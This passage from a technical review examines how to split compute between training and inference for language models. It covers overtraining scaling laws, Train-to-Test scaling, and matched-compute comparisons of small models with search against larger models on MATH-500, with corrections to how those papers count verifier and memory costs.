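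Sardana and colleagues tested how well the law holds for heavily overtrained models. They trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters on between 10 and 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss kept falling as the ratio rose, even for the smallest model at 10,000 tokens per parameter, but more slowly than a law fitted only to ordinary ratios would predict. Refitting the exponents to all 47 models raises the estimate of how far a model can be shrunk from ten times to about 22 times, so the exact limit is very uncertain. Meta's Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, already has a ratio of about 1,875 tokens per parameter.

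### Adding the compute for use

Sardana and colleagues minimised lifetime compute, 6ND + 2NT, at a fixed loss, where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and T the number of inference tokens. They found the best N and D numerically because the problem has no closed-form solution when T is above zero.

In the example of a 7-billion-parameter model replacing a 13-billion-parameter one at 2 trillion inference tokens, the 17% saving is 1.7 × 10²² FLOP. The larger model therefore uses about 10²³ FLOP in total, with 5.2 × 10²² for inference and the rest for training. Training the smaller model takes about 1.3 trillion tokens instead of 0.6 trillion, which adds roughly 0.7 × 10²² FLOP, but running it saves 2.4 × 10²². The saving offsets the extra training compute after about 0.6 trillion inference tokens.

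The more inference tokens a model will process, the smaller it should be for a given quality. To match the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model over 10 trillion inference tokens, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much data, which saves 28% of the compute. To match a 7-billion-parameter model over only 100 billion inference tokens, the best choice is only slightly smaller, at 6 billion parameters.

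Counting only FLOP understates the case for small models, because hardware typically runs much less efficiently when generating text than when training. Sardana and colleagues assumed a fiftyfold difference in efficiency. Under that assumption, a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model serving 2 trillion tokens costs 36% more than the cheapest model of equal quality, although it uses only 1.3% more FLOP than the compute-optimal one.

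A developer whose demand forecast is wrong by a factor of two will still choose better than one who assumes no demand. *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* (2025) nevertheless calls the method impractical because it needs a forecast of demand.

### Why the two budgets should be similar

In Epoch AI's essay on dividing compute, Ege Erdil considers a developer that can freely trade training compute for inference compute. Suppose the developer uses 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ FLOP) for training and 100 for inference, and that ten times more training allows ten times less inference at the same quality. It can then use 10 zettaFLOP for each, which cuts the total from 101 to 20. It could save compute in the same way if it had started with too much training.

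The general rule takes one line of calculus. If β orders of magnitude of training replace α orders of magnitude of inference (these are not the exponents of the Chinchilla law), then a small swap changes total compute by an amount proportional to α × inference − β × training. At the minimum this must be zero, so the best share for training is

α / (α + β)

With the average exchange rates in the earlier table, the rule assigns training 37% of total compute for overtraining, 50% for tree search, 59% for sampling when answers are hard to check and 67% when they are easy to check. Jones's rate gives 54%. The training and inference budgets would differ by a factor of ten only if the exchange rate were above ten or below a tenth, and no measured technique comes close to either.

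This also improves on choosing between the 10²⁷ model and the 10²⁴ one. Suppose the developer expects a million questions of 1,000 tokens each, checking answers takes little compute, and two orders of magnitude of inference compute can replace one of training compute across the whole range. The large model takes about 10²⁷ FLOP in total, nearly all of it for training. The smallest takes about 3 × 10²⁸, nearly all of it for search. The best choice is a model that takes about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and another 2 × 10²⁵ to answer all the questions. Its total of 6 × 10²⁵ is about one-seventeenth of the large model's. So at equal compute, a smaller model with search can easily outperform the large one, but a much smaller model does far worse.

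Erdil's argument fails once a developer can no longer save inference compute by using more compute in training. A very popular model may have every inference-saving technique at its limit and still use most of its compute on inference. Erdil also ignores memory limits and the falling price of compute, and assumes that the developer knows future demand. The argument has a further problem when different people pay for training and inference. A developer that charges by the token may have less reason to save inference compute than its customers do, and a user who downloads the model can't move any compute back into training.

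### Train-to-Test scaling

Sardana and colleagues included inference compute but assumed that the model answers each question only once. Roberts and colleagues added repeated attempts, in what they call Train-to-Test scaling. They ask how large a model to train, and on how much data, if the developer knows that users will sample from it many times for each question.

They fitted two different laws to check that the answer didn't depend on the form. The first extends the Chinchilla law with a term for the number of attempts, k:

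L(N, D, k) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Here L is the average of −log(pass@k), so it falls as the chance of at least one correct attempt rises. With an inference budget of C FLOP per token, k is C/2N, and the last term becomes G × (2N/C)^γ. This grows with N, since a larger model gets fewer attempts. At a fixed training budget, the best size now satisfies

αA/N^α = βB/D^β + γG(2N/C)^γ

The extra term on the right makes the best model smaller than Chinchilla's and leaves more training compute for data. The formula implies that this effect weakens as the inference budget grows, though Roberts and colleagues found their recommendations fairly stable across the budgets they tried.

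Under this first law, going from one attempt to ten improves L by the same amount for every model. That conflicts with Levi's theory, in which training changes how fast failures fall with extra attempts.

The second law allows for such differences. It predicts loss from N and D, then uses the loss to predict both the average success rate μ and a number ν that describes how tightly the success rates of individual questions cluster around it. These define a Beta distribution with parameters a = μν and b = (1 − μ)ν, and coverage follows as

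pass@k = 1 − B(a, b + k) / B(a, b)

where B is the beta function.

#### The models and the tasks

Roberts and colleagues used 106 checkpoints (saved models) with 5 million to 901 million parameters, trained on roughly 50 million to 120 billion tokens. Of these, 85 came from an earlier scaling study. They were not as heavily overtrained as is optimal under the new laws, so the team trained 21 more (listed as 16 in one place in the paper).

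All the models are tiny by current standards, so the tasks had to be easy. Four were existing benchmarks: LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, and ARC-Easy, SciQ and OpenBookQA, which consist of science questions. The other four were sets of 1,000 short completions that the team generated with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, covering factual recall, arithmetic, everyday causes and spatial relations. In one item, the model has to complete "The capital of Egypt is" with "Cairo".

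The team measured the probability that each model assigned to the correct answer, without having the model generate answers, and used it to calculate the chance of producing that answer at least once in k attempts. This is equivalent to having a perfect judge that picks out the correct answer whenever it appears among the attempts. Some scores are far below the 25% that guessing would earn on a four-way multiple-choice test because the model has to produce the exact answer.

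#### Results

In the direct comparison, every model had a training budget of 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and an inference budget of 2 × 10⁹ FLOP per token. The numbers of attempts below follow from the model sizes.

| Task | Best overtrained model | pass@k | Chinchilla-optimal model | pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 37M, 27 attempts | 49.9% | 455M, 2.2 attempts | 27.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 37M, 27 | 1.4% | 901M, 1.1 | 0.3% |
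| SciQ | 37M, 27 | 1.2% | 611M, 1.6 | 0.22% |
| ARC-Easy | 149M, 6.7 | 0.14% | 611M, 1.6 | 0.07% |
| Factual recall | 84M, 12 | 14.6% | 901M, 1.1 | 5.8% |
| Arithmetic | 37M, 27 | 57.9% | 901M, 1.1 | 18.4% |
| Everyday causes | 37M, 27 | 8.1% | 901M, 1.1 | 1.4% |
| Spatial relations | 37M, 27 | 6.0% | 901M, 1.1 | 1.1% |

The small overtrained model wins in all eight rows. At this training budget, a 37-million-parameter model is trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter, while the 901-million-parameter model is trained on about five, well under the customary 20. This undertrained model, the largest in the set, is the comparison model in five of the eight rows. It was the best available for a single attempt, but LAMBADA is the cleaner comparison because the comparison model there has the customary ratio. The overtrained model still leads by a large margin on LAMBADA.

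Both laws also predicted the overtrained models reasonably well when Roberts and colleagues fitted them only to the original 85 models. The first law, whose assumption is less plausible, did better, with an average error of 2.8% against 8.4% for the second. Both predicted somewhat better performance than the models achieved, which is consistent with Sardana and colleagues' finding that laws fitted at ordinary ratios overstate the benefit of extra data.

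Few people use a model straight from pretraining, and overtrained models are known to be harder to fine-tune. The team therefore trained the models further on the three science benchmarks, either on questions and answers or on answers alone. Overtrained models kept their lead in all six comparisons. On SciQ, they scored 56.1% against 29.0% after training on questions and answers, and 66.8% against 57.6% after training on answers alone. The recommended amount of overtraining fell a little but stayed well above Chinchilla's.

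These tests don't include reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that produces reasoning models. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a law for dividing a training budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rises from about 20% for a model of 50 million parameters to 28% for one of 680 million, and the best amount of pretraining data stays close to Chinchilla's. The two papers are compatible because the second one's budget excludes inference compute, so it doesn't count the compute a small model saves on each attempt.

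#### What the law leaves open

The table above compares models at equal total compute even though training and inference have separate caps, because two models that use both allowances in full also use the same total, however many questions they answer. But the law doesn't include the number of tokens the model will serve, so a developer can't use it to decide whether to move compute from one allowance to the other. Erdil's rule addresses that question.

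The perfect judge matters more. A judge that can pick "Cairo" out of 27 attempts at naming the capital of Egypt must already have the answer, so the user could get it directly from the judge. The result applies more naturally to code with good tests or to formal proofs, but none of the eight tasks is of that kind.

The forecasts also extend to training budgets of 10²⁵ FLOP, about 400,000 times the largest budget in the experiments. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size, because lower compute per attempt favours smaller models under any scaling law of this kind. The team says it plans to test larger models.

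Ellis-Mohr and colleagues observed in 2025 that studies of total compute had minimised pretraining loss and left out search. Train-to-Test scaling includes search but does not add training and inference compute into one total. Levi's theory covers that total but does not include model size. A developer would need a law that minimises 6ND + 2NkT, plus the compute for checking, at a required accuracy. If the judge sometimes accepts wrong answers, a small model may not reach that accuracy at any k, and the best model size would then be larger than Roberts and colleagues' formulas give.

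## Matched-compute experiments on mathematics problems

Mathematics problems are convenient for comparing larger models with small models that use search. Each problem has a short final answer, so researchers can grade the results mechanically, while the model and its verifier have to work without the answer key. The three main experiments, from 2024 and 2025, all use the 500 competition problems in MATH-500 but treat compute differently. Snell and colleagues match lifetime compute, including training, while Wu and colleagues match only inference compute per question. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, compare models of very different sizes and list the compute for some of them, but don't match it.

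### Revisions and guided search against a model 14 times larger

In the experiment by Snell and colleagues, the small model is PaLM 2-S*, a Google model they could sample from heavily. The large model has about 14 times as many parameters, was trained on the same amount of data, and gives one answer to each question, with no search.

The small model searches in one of two ways. In guided search, the model stays unchanged and a process reward model scores each step of its solutions. To train this verifier, the team sampled 16 solutions to each training question and had the model finish each solution 16 times from every step. Each step's target score was the share of continuations from that step that reached the right answer. The team first tried a public set of human labels, but even best-of-N sampling could exploit the resulting verifier. They suspect the labels transferred badly because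 the labelled solutions came from GPT-4 rather than PaLM 2.

Guided search used either beam search or best-of-N with a weighted vote, and which did better depended on the difficulty of the question. On easy questions, beam search got worse as its budget grew, apparently because it found solutions that the verifier overrated. Some of these solutions were full of repeated, empty steps, and others were only one or two steps long. On questions of medium difficulty, beam search did better than best-of-N. On the hardest fifth of questions, no method made much progress.

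The other way to search is revision. The team fine-tuned the model on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one, so that it learned to correct its own mistakes. At inference it writes a chain of answers, each with its latest four in context. About 38% of correct answers became wrong at the next revision, so the system uses the verifier or a majority vote to choose among all the answers in the chain instead of taking the last one. A single long chain worked best on easy questions, while several shorter chains in parallel often worked better on harder ones.

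The best settings depended on difficulty, so the team sorted the questions into five groups by the small model's success rate and chose settings for each group. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, the preprint of the same work, that they chose the settings on half of each group's questions and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. With settings chosen this way, the small model could match or nearly match ordinary best-of-N using a quarter of the compute.

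The break-even formula, with the verifier included, sets the small model's compute allowance for the comparison with the large model. At M = 14, the allowance is about 258 times the normal inference compute if the developer expects 0.08 inference tokens per training token, 63 times if it expects 0.40, and 16 times if it expects 11. The paper describes the middle case as roughly equal numbers of inference and training tokens, but truly equal numbers would give an allowance of only about 34 times.

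The table gives the small model's accuracy relative to the large model's. If the large model solved 50% of a group, +21.6% would mean the small model solved about 61%.

| Method and difficulty | Ratio 0.08 (258×) | Ratio 0.40 (63×) | Ratio 11 (16×) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revisions, easy | +21.6% | +16.7% | +5.4% |
| Revisions, medium | +27.8% | +3.5% | −24.3% |
| Revisions, hard | +11.8% | −11.9% | −37.2% |
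| Guided search, easy | +19.1% | +2.2% | +2.0% |
| Guided search, medium | −5.6% | −35.6% | −30.6% |
| Guided search, hard | 0.0% | −35.3% | −52.9% |

For each method, the values for easy questions at the lowest ratio, medium questions at the middle ratio and hard questions at the highest ratio are certain. The placement of the other six values is inferred from the trends the paper describes, in which the small model does worse relative to the larger one as its compute allowance shrinks.

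With revisions, the small model wins six of the nine comparisons. With guided search, it wins three, two of them by only about 2%, and ties one. The paper's main claim, that a small model with search can outperform one 14 times larger, therefore depends mostly on using revisions and on the developer expecting little use or easy questions. A company with a popular product would be in the right-hand column, where the small model wins only on easy questions.

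### What the 14-fold comparison leaves out

Even the right-hand column favors the small model, because it counts the verifier's compute for both models, although only the small one uses a verifier. Counting it for the small model alone lowers the allowance at the highest ratio from 16 to about 9. At the lowest ratio the allowance barely changes, from 258 to 251, because nearly all of it comes from the saving in training compute. The count also covers only generated tokens, so it leaves out any compute for rereading earlier answers during revision.

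The compute comparison leaves out the 2,048 samples per question used to estimate difficulty. That is 8 times the small model's whole allowance at the lowest ratio and 130 times at the highest. Snell and colleagues suggest in the preprint that a system could reuse these samples for the search itself. This would help, but the samples would still exceed all three allowances. The comparison with the large model also groups questions by the true success rate, which requires the answer key. When the team estimated difficulty from the verifier's scores instead, they saw similar trends, though some of the benefit disappeared at large budgets.

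The paper also leaves out the compute for fine-tuning, on the grounds that it is negligible beside pretraining. But part of the small model's advantage seems to come from this extra training on MATH questions, and the paper describes no such training for the large model. In an appendix, Snell and colleagues repeat the comparison without a verifier, using majority voting instead. The original small model generally does worse than the large model. The version fine-tuned for revisions can beat the large model on easy and medium questions, even when its samples are independent and it isn't revising anything.

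The same appendix reports a test with a deliberately weakened verifier. The verifier's score p is the estimated probability that a solution is correct, and the team replaced it with 1 − p at random 20% of the time. The small model could still beat the larger one on easy and medium questions when the developer expected little use. So the result doesn't require an excellent verifier, at least if the errors are random. Systematic errors, such as overrating very short solutions, could do more harm because search tends to find the solutions that the verifier overrates.

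### REBASE, a cheaper tree search

Wu and colleagues compared two versions of Llemma, an open-weight model for mathematics, with 7 and 34 billion parameters, and let both search. They fine-tuned the two models on the same worked solutions and used the same verifier for both, a process reward model that they built from the larger one.

The paper's tree search, REBASE, is meant to avoid the heaviest use of compute in Monte Carlo tree search, the usual method for board games. REBASE evaluates each step using only the verifier's scores, whereas Monte Carlo search relies partly on exploring what follows from the step, and much of the text this generates never becomes part of a finished solution. In these experiments, Monte Carlo search did worse than plain sampling at every compute budget.

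To produce N solutions, the model first writes N different opening steps, and the verifier scores each one. The search then divides its budget among them. Step j gets

W_j = Round(B × exp(R_j/T) / Σₖ exp(R_k/T))

continuations, where R_j is the step's score, B is the number of solutions still unfinished and T controls how strongly the search favours high scores. Wu and colleagues set T to 0.1. The model writes that many next steps from each step, the verifier scores them, and the process repeats until every solution is finished. A vote or the verifier then picks one.

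If N is 4 and the opening steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, the formula gives them 2.6, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.05 continuations, which round to 3, 1, 0 and 0. The search drops the two weakest openings but still continues the second-best. A larger T spreads the continuations more evenly.

REBASE made much better use of inference compute than ordinary sampling, not counting the verifier's compute. With 32 solutions and a weighted vote, the 7-billion-parameter Llemma solved 46.8% of MATH-500. With ordinary sampling, it solved 45.5% using 256 solutions and nearly seven times the compute. Almost all the gain was on the harder problems, which the benchmark's creators rated levels 3 to 5, and the two methods did about equally well on levels 1 and 2.

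### Counting the verifier

Wu and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter model needs about half as much inference compute as the 34-billion-parameter model for similar accuracy, but their FLOP figures appear to exclude the verifier. For 32 sampled solutions from the small model, they list the same 125.4 × 10¹² FLOP per MATH problem whether they choose the answer by plain majority vote, which needs no verifier, or by a vote weighted by the 34-billion-parameter verifier. That figure is exactly 32 times what they list for a single answer.

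Counting the verifier changes the comparison a lot. If a verifier with V parameters reads every generated token once, each token costs 2(N + V) FLOP instead of 2N. When both models search with the same verifier, the number of attempts the small model can make for each attempt by the large one is

(N_large + V) / (N_small + V)

Without a verifier, a 34-billion-parameter model uses 4.9 times as much compute per sample as a 7-billion-parameter model, but the ratio falls to 1.7 when a 34-billion-parameter verifier checks each sample. With a very large verifier, the two models need almost the same compute per sample, because most of it goes to checking.

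The table adds the verifier's compute to some of the paper's results. REBASE here uses a weighted vote, and all FLOP figures are per problem.

| Model and method | Solutions | FLOP without verifier | FLOP with verifier | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, majority vote | 32 | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | No verifier | 41.0% |
| 34B, majority vote | 8 | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | No verifier | 39.9% |
| 7B, REBASE | 32 | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 8.7 × 10¹⁴ | 46.8% |
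| 34B, REBASE | 8 | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | 3.5 × 10¹⁴ | 42.9% |
| 34B, REBASE | 32 | 7.1 × 10¹⁴ | 14 × 10¹⁴ | 49.2% |

The small model with REBASE scores 3.9 percentage points higher than the large model with 8 solutions. It uses slightly less compute if the verifier's compute is not counted, but about two and a half times as much if it is. With that much compute, the large model could write about 20 solutions and would probably score near 47%, judging by its results at 8 and 32, so the small model's advantage roughly disappears. For methods that use the verifier, counting its compute also raises the small model's claimed requirement from half the large model's compute to about one and a half times as much.

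The large model also peaks higher in the paper's table, at 49.2% against 46.8%. The abstract states that the small model with REBASE consistently outperforms the large one "across all tested inference strategies". The body of the paper makes the narrower claim that the small model with REBASE beats the large model with a standard majority vote at every budget.

The fairest comparison in the paper is the plain majority vote, because both models have the same fine-tuning, both use search, and there is no verifier to leave out of the compute count. On MATH-500, the small model leads by 1.1 points with somewhat less compute, but this is within the margin of error, since the standard error of a single score on 500 problems is about 2 points. On GSM8K, which consists of grade-school word problems, the large model leads 84.3% to 80.0% but uses about a fifth more compute. Neither size is clearly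 better at this budget.

In a separate test, Wu and colleagues used Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters to find the best model size for a given inference budget on GSM8K. They fitted the relationship

log₁₀ C = 1.19 log₁₀ N + 2.03

where C is the inference budget in FLOP per question and N is the best number of parameters. For a budget of 2.2 × 10¹² FLOP the best size is about 460 million parameters. For a budget 64 times larger it is about 15 billion, or 33 times larger. The compute left for extra attempts therefore only about doubles. On these problems, someone with more to spend on each question should put most of it into a larger model and only a little into more search. The fit comes from five old models on easy problems, and again appears to exclude the verifier. Including it would presumably favour larger models still more, since a fixed verifier adds proportionally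 more to each attempt by a small model.

### A 1-billion-parameter model against one of 405 billion

About six months after the first version of Snell and colleagues' paper, Liu and colleagues tested a size difference much larger than 14-fold. They compared Llama-3.2-1B, an open-weight model from Meta, with Llama-3.1-405B, one of the largest open-weight models of its time. The small model solved 72.2% of MATH-500 with 512 attempts per problem, and the large model solved 71.4%.

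The large model gave one answer per problem, without search. It wrote out its reasoning, but more briefly than a reasoning model would. The small model could use best-of-N, beam search or a variant that splits the beam search into independent branches to keep the solutions diverse. Liu and colleagues tested seven open process reward models, with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. They don't say which one they used for the 1-billion-parameter model's result, but all seven are larger than that model.

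The small model often failed to put its final answer in the required format, so the team also used a second helper, Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B, to extract the answers. This probably added little accuracy, because copying out an answer is much easier than finding one. But anyone repeating the result would need some way to do the same extraction.

At equal inference compute, the number of attempts the 1-billion-parameter model can make depends almost entirely on the verifier's size. If all attempts have the same length and the 405-billion-parameter model answers once, the small model can make 405/(1 + V) attempts, where V is the verifier's parameter count in billions. That is 405 attempts if checking takes no compute, 162 with a verifier of 1.5 billion parameters, 51 with one of 7 billion and fewer than 6 with one of 72 billion. The small model made 512 attempts, which exceeds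 all of these limits.

Liu and colleagues list compute for a different pair, Llama-3.2-3B and the same large model. The 3-billion-parameter model solved 75.6% of MATH-500 and, according to the paper, used 28% less inference compute. The list has no separate entry for the verifier. Including a verifier with V billion parameters would multiply the small model's generation compute by 1 + V/3. The small model would then use more inference compute than the large one even with the smallest verifier, about 1.1 times as much. It would use 2.4 times as much with a 7-billion-parameter verifier and 18 times as much with a 72-billion-parameter one.

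The paper's comparison of total compute looks more impressive, at 1.62 × 10²³ FLOP for the 3-billion-parameter model and 3.65 × 10²⁵ for the large one. Almost all of both totals is pretraining. This is an extreme case of the lifetime budget, in which a developer trains a model to answer one test set and then stops. The small model's total also leaves out the training of the verifier. A 72-billion-parameter verifier built on a model with as much training data as Llama-3.1-405B, about 15 trillion tokens, would take 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Including it would shrink the small model's advantage from a factor of 225 to about 5. That is still a large reduction in compute, but it requires someone to have trained a fairly large model.

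The paper's comparison of reasoning models has a similar problem. With search, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger Chinese reasoning model, solved 83.3% of AIME24, compared with 79.8% for DeepSeek-R1. AIME24 is the 2024 edition of a hard American competition for school students. On MATH-500, DeepSeek-R1 stayed ahead by 97.3% to 95.2%, despite the abstract's claim that the small model beats it. The training compute listed for the small model also excludes the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, although the small model depended on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

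The inference figures for this pair also need correcting. The paper reports that DeepSeek-R1 used about five times as much inference compute as the 7-billion-parameter model. Its training figure for DeepSeek-R1 matches a count of all 671 billion parameters, but DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture-of-experts model that activates only about 37 billion of them for each token. If the inference figure uses the same count, DeepSeek-R1 used only about a quarter as much inference compute as the small model, before adding the compute for a verifier.

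### Giving the larger model a search too

Liu and colleagues also ran search on Qwen2.5 models of every size. These experiments show what happens when the larger model can use search too, though they don't match compute.

| Qwen2.5 model | One answer | Majority vote | Best search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 31.6% | 47.2% | 76.4% |
| 1.5B | 54.4% | 68.4% | 85.6% |
| 3B | 64.0% | 77.0% | 87.6% |
| 7B | 76.8% | 83.6% | 91.0% |
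| 14B | 80.2% | 85.6% | 91.0% |
| 32B | 82.4% | 87.0% | 90.6% |
| 72B | 83.8% | 87.2% | 91.8% |

Search adds 44.8 points for the smallest model and 8 for the largest. A model with as few as 1.5 billion parameters beats the 72-billion-parameter model if only the smaller one searches. When both search, the largest model is ahead again, but its lead over the 7-billion-parameter model is less than a point, down from 7 points when each answered once.

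How much compute this saves again depends on the verifier. With the 72-billion-parameter verifier, Qwen2.5-7B reached 91.0%, and each attempt used a little over half as much compute as an attempt by the 72-billion-parameter model. With a 7-billion-parameter verifier, it reached 88.0%, still slightly above the 87.2% that the largest model gets from a majority vote. If both made the same number of attempts of similar length, the smaller system used about a fifth of the compute. This is probably the best result for small models in the three studies, because both sides search and the verifier is small enough that counting its compute doesn't reverse the conclusion.

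This evidence would be stronger if it came from a harder test. Four models of very different sizes all score about 91% with search, which suggests that they are near the limit of what the benchmark or the verifier allows. On three-quarters of the problems, Qwen2.5-72B's single attempts are correct more than 80% of the time. A larger model can't show much of an advantage on problems that a smaller model can also solve.

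Other replications have had mixed results. Snell and colleagues point out that a team at the company Hugging Face reproduced their main finding with Llama and other open models. An informal follow-up on MATH-500 tested several sizes of Llama and Qwen2.5 and counted all the inference compute, including that used by an 8-billion-parameter verifier. Smaller models gained more from search, but the larger ones still reached higher accuracy, in some cases with the same total compute or less. Majority voting sometimes improved accuracy more per unit of compute than the verifier did, because scoring every solution used so much compute.

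### Verifiers on unfamiliar models and harder problems

Snell and colleagues trained a verifier on their own model's solutions. Most users would have to use one trained for a different model, and Liu and colleagues found that this often works badly. Llama-3.1-8B did worse when it searched with some of the older verifiers than when it used a majority vote. The effect was worst for beam search, because an inaccurate score partway through a solution misdirects the steps that follow.

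One example problem asks for the smallest multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. With one verifier, the search settled on 660, which uses 6 instead of 2. With another verifier, the same model found the right answer, 2,220. Each verifier gave its search's final answer a score of 0.81. The correct solution took 2,419 tokens and the wrong one 890. More generally, one of the two verifiers led to solutions with nearly twice as many tokens as the other for the same number of attempts. Two searches with 256 attempts can therefore differ in compute by nearly a factor of two, even without counting the compute used by the verifier.

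Choosing the correct answer from many attempts is even more difficult on harder problems. On AIME24, making more attempts greatly raised the chance that at least one was correct, but the accuracy of the chosen answers improved only moderately. The 1-billion-parameter Llama solved five of the 30 problems (16.7%) at its ordinary budget and three (10.0%) with 512 attempts, while Llama-3.1-405B solved seven (23.3%) with one attempt. With so few problems, the drop from five to three could be chance, but the small model did not repeat its narrow win on MATH-500.

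Extra training helped more than search did. Qwen2.5-7B with the 72-billion-parameter verifier reached 36.7% on AIME24, while a model of the same size trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs reached 63.3% with a single answer. On MATH-500 the two were almost level, at 91.0% and 92.4%. This agrees with Snell and colleagues' finding, from much weaker models, that a larger model usually beat a smaller one with search on hard questions. Here, though, the model that beat search was a better-trained one of the same size.

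Small test sets also make the narrowest wins hard to interpret. On MATH-500, the 1-billion-parameter model beat the 405-billion-parameter one by four problems out of 500. Liu and colleagues could choose among seven verifiers, three kinds of search and several ways of combining scores. They don't describe making that choice on one set of problems and testing on another, as Snell and colleagues did. Picking the best combination on the test itself would be enough to produce a lead of that size. MATH has also been public since 2021, so newer models may have seen its problems in training. If so, search may partly be retrieving answers that a model has memorised but doesn't reliably give on the first attempt.

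The experiment that would best answer the question for current models would use recent problems, let both models search, fine-tune them the same way and count the compute used by every verifier. None of the three studies meets all of these conditions. Roberts and colleagues' 2026 tests, in which both models sample, come closest in how they match compute budgets, but they use tiny models, easy tasks and a perfect verifier. The mathematics results can show that a smaller model sometimes wins at a particular budget with a particular verifier, but they can't establish how much search would make up for a smaller model size on harder problems, where the smaller model's coverage and the verifier's accuracy both change.

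These results also depend on the form of the answer. A majority or weighted vote groups solutions by their final answer, which works when correct solutions all end in the same number or expression. Two correct proofs of a theorem seldom match word for word, so a small model writing proofs would need a proof checker or a reliable judge. Snell and colleagues say it is unclear how far their findings extend beyond mathematics and other work that is easy to check.

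## Experiments that count memory and time as well as arithmetic

The mathematics experiments count only each model's arithmetic, but arithmetic is often not what limits a chip's speed. To write one token, the chip reads every weight of the model from memory and does about two floating-point operations (FLOP) with each. If each weight is stored in two bytes (16 bits), this is about one FLOP per byte. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, calculates that Nvidia's H100 can do 295 FLOP in the time it takes to read a byte. A chip that handles one request at a time therefore leaves more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity unused.

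Data centres reduce this waste by batching. The chip processes many requests together, so it reads each weight once and uses it for all of them. Batching doesn't help with the key-value cache, which stores the numbers that attention needs for each earlier token (its keys and values) so that the model doesn't have to compute them again. Each text has its own cache, and the chip normally reads all of it for every new token.

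In a large batch, the caches can take up more memory than the model's weights. For Llama-3-8B at 16 bits, Singh calculates that the chip reads more cache than weights once each text passes 122,500 tokens in a batch of one, 3,800 in a batch of 32, and 479 in a batch of 256. For Llama-3-70B, the corresponding lengths are 427,200, 13,400 and 1,700. The lengths are shorter for the smaller model because it has about a ninth of the parameters but its cache is two-fifths as large.

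### Putting memory reads and arithmetic on one scale

Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, convert memory reads into arithmetic at the chip's own ratio of FLOP to bytes. For an output of L tokens after a short prompt, their cost model comes to roughly

2NL + I × b × L²/2

where N is the number of parameters, b is the number of bytes of cache per token, and I is the FLOP the chip can do in the time it takes to read one byte. The second term contains L² because the cache grows with the output and the chip reads it again at every step. The full model also includes the arithmetic of attention, which adds only a few per cent to the second term in the example below. It leaves out the cost of reading the weights because a large batch shares it among many requests.

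Qwen3 is a family of open-weight reasoning models from Alibaba. Kim, Ewer and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Bits Are Equal*, list 144 KB of cache per token for the 4-billion-parameter version and 256 KB for the 32-billion-parameter one. On Nvidia's B200, where I is about 281, the formula gives these costs in equivalent FLOP:

| | 4B, 1,000 tokens | 32B, 1,000 tokens | 4B, 30,000 tokens | 32B, 30,000 tokens |
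|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.8 × 10¹³ | 6.6 × 10¹³ | 0.02 × 10¹⁶ | 0.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Reading the cache | 2.1 × 10¹³ | 3.7 × 10¹³ | 1.9 × 10¹⁶ | 3.3 × 10¹⁶ |
| Total | 2.9 × 10¹³ | 10.2 × 10¹³ | 1.9 × 10¹⁶ | 3.5 × 10¹⁶ |

Counting only arithmetic, one answer from the large model uses as many resources as eight from the small one. With the cache included, it uses as many as 3.6 short answers or 1.9 long ones. At 30,000 tokens, reading the small model's cache takes 77 times the resources of its arithmetic. The comparisons in FLOP therefore allow a small model far too many attempts if it has to reason at length in a busy data centre.

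### The size at which longer reasoning starts to pay

Sadhukhan and colleagues applied this cost model to Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, using problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent coding contest problems. They increased inference compute either by allowing longer chains of reasoning or by sampling more attempts, in which case they measured coverage.

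In both cases, using a larger model was the better choice below about 14 billion parameters. The 14-billion-parameter model beat the 4- and 8-billion-parameter ones even at accuracies below 40%, and the smallest model was the best choice only where accuracy was negligible. Only the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models gained from chains of more than 10,000 tokens. Choosing by the new cost model instead of by FLOP cut the resources needed for a given accuracy by up to a factor of three. The larger model's win in the sampling test is fairly convincing because the test assumes a perfect verifier, which usually favours small models, though each AIME has only 30 problems.

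Cache size grows slowly with model size. In the Qwen3 family, doubling the parameters makes the cache only 1.18 times larger. Counting arithmetic alone, 8,000 tokens from the 14-billion-parameter model require as much computation as about 24,000 from the 4-billion-parameter model, which is enough to finish most of the tasks. When the cache accounts for most of the resources used, those 8,000 tokens are equivalent to only about 9,000 from the smaller model.

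The 14-billion-parameter threshold doesn't apply to all models. Among Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the 7-billion-parameter model was usually the best choice. It needs 1.75 GB of cache for 32,000 tokens, while the next size up needs 6 GB, more than three times as much for twice the parameters. A developer can therefore lower the threshold by designing a small model with a small cache.

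Sparse attention lowers it too, because each new token reads only part of the cache. If each token in the example read at most 1,024 earlier ones, a 30,000-token answer would take about one-twelfth of the resources on the small model and about one-eighth on the large one. The small model could then make 2.8 attempts with the resources the large model uses for one, up from 1.9. Sadhukhan and colleagues found that with sparse attention, models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were again the best choice over a wider range of budgets.

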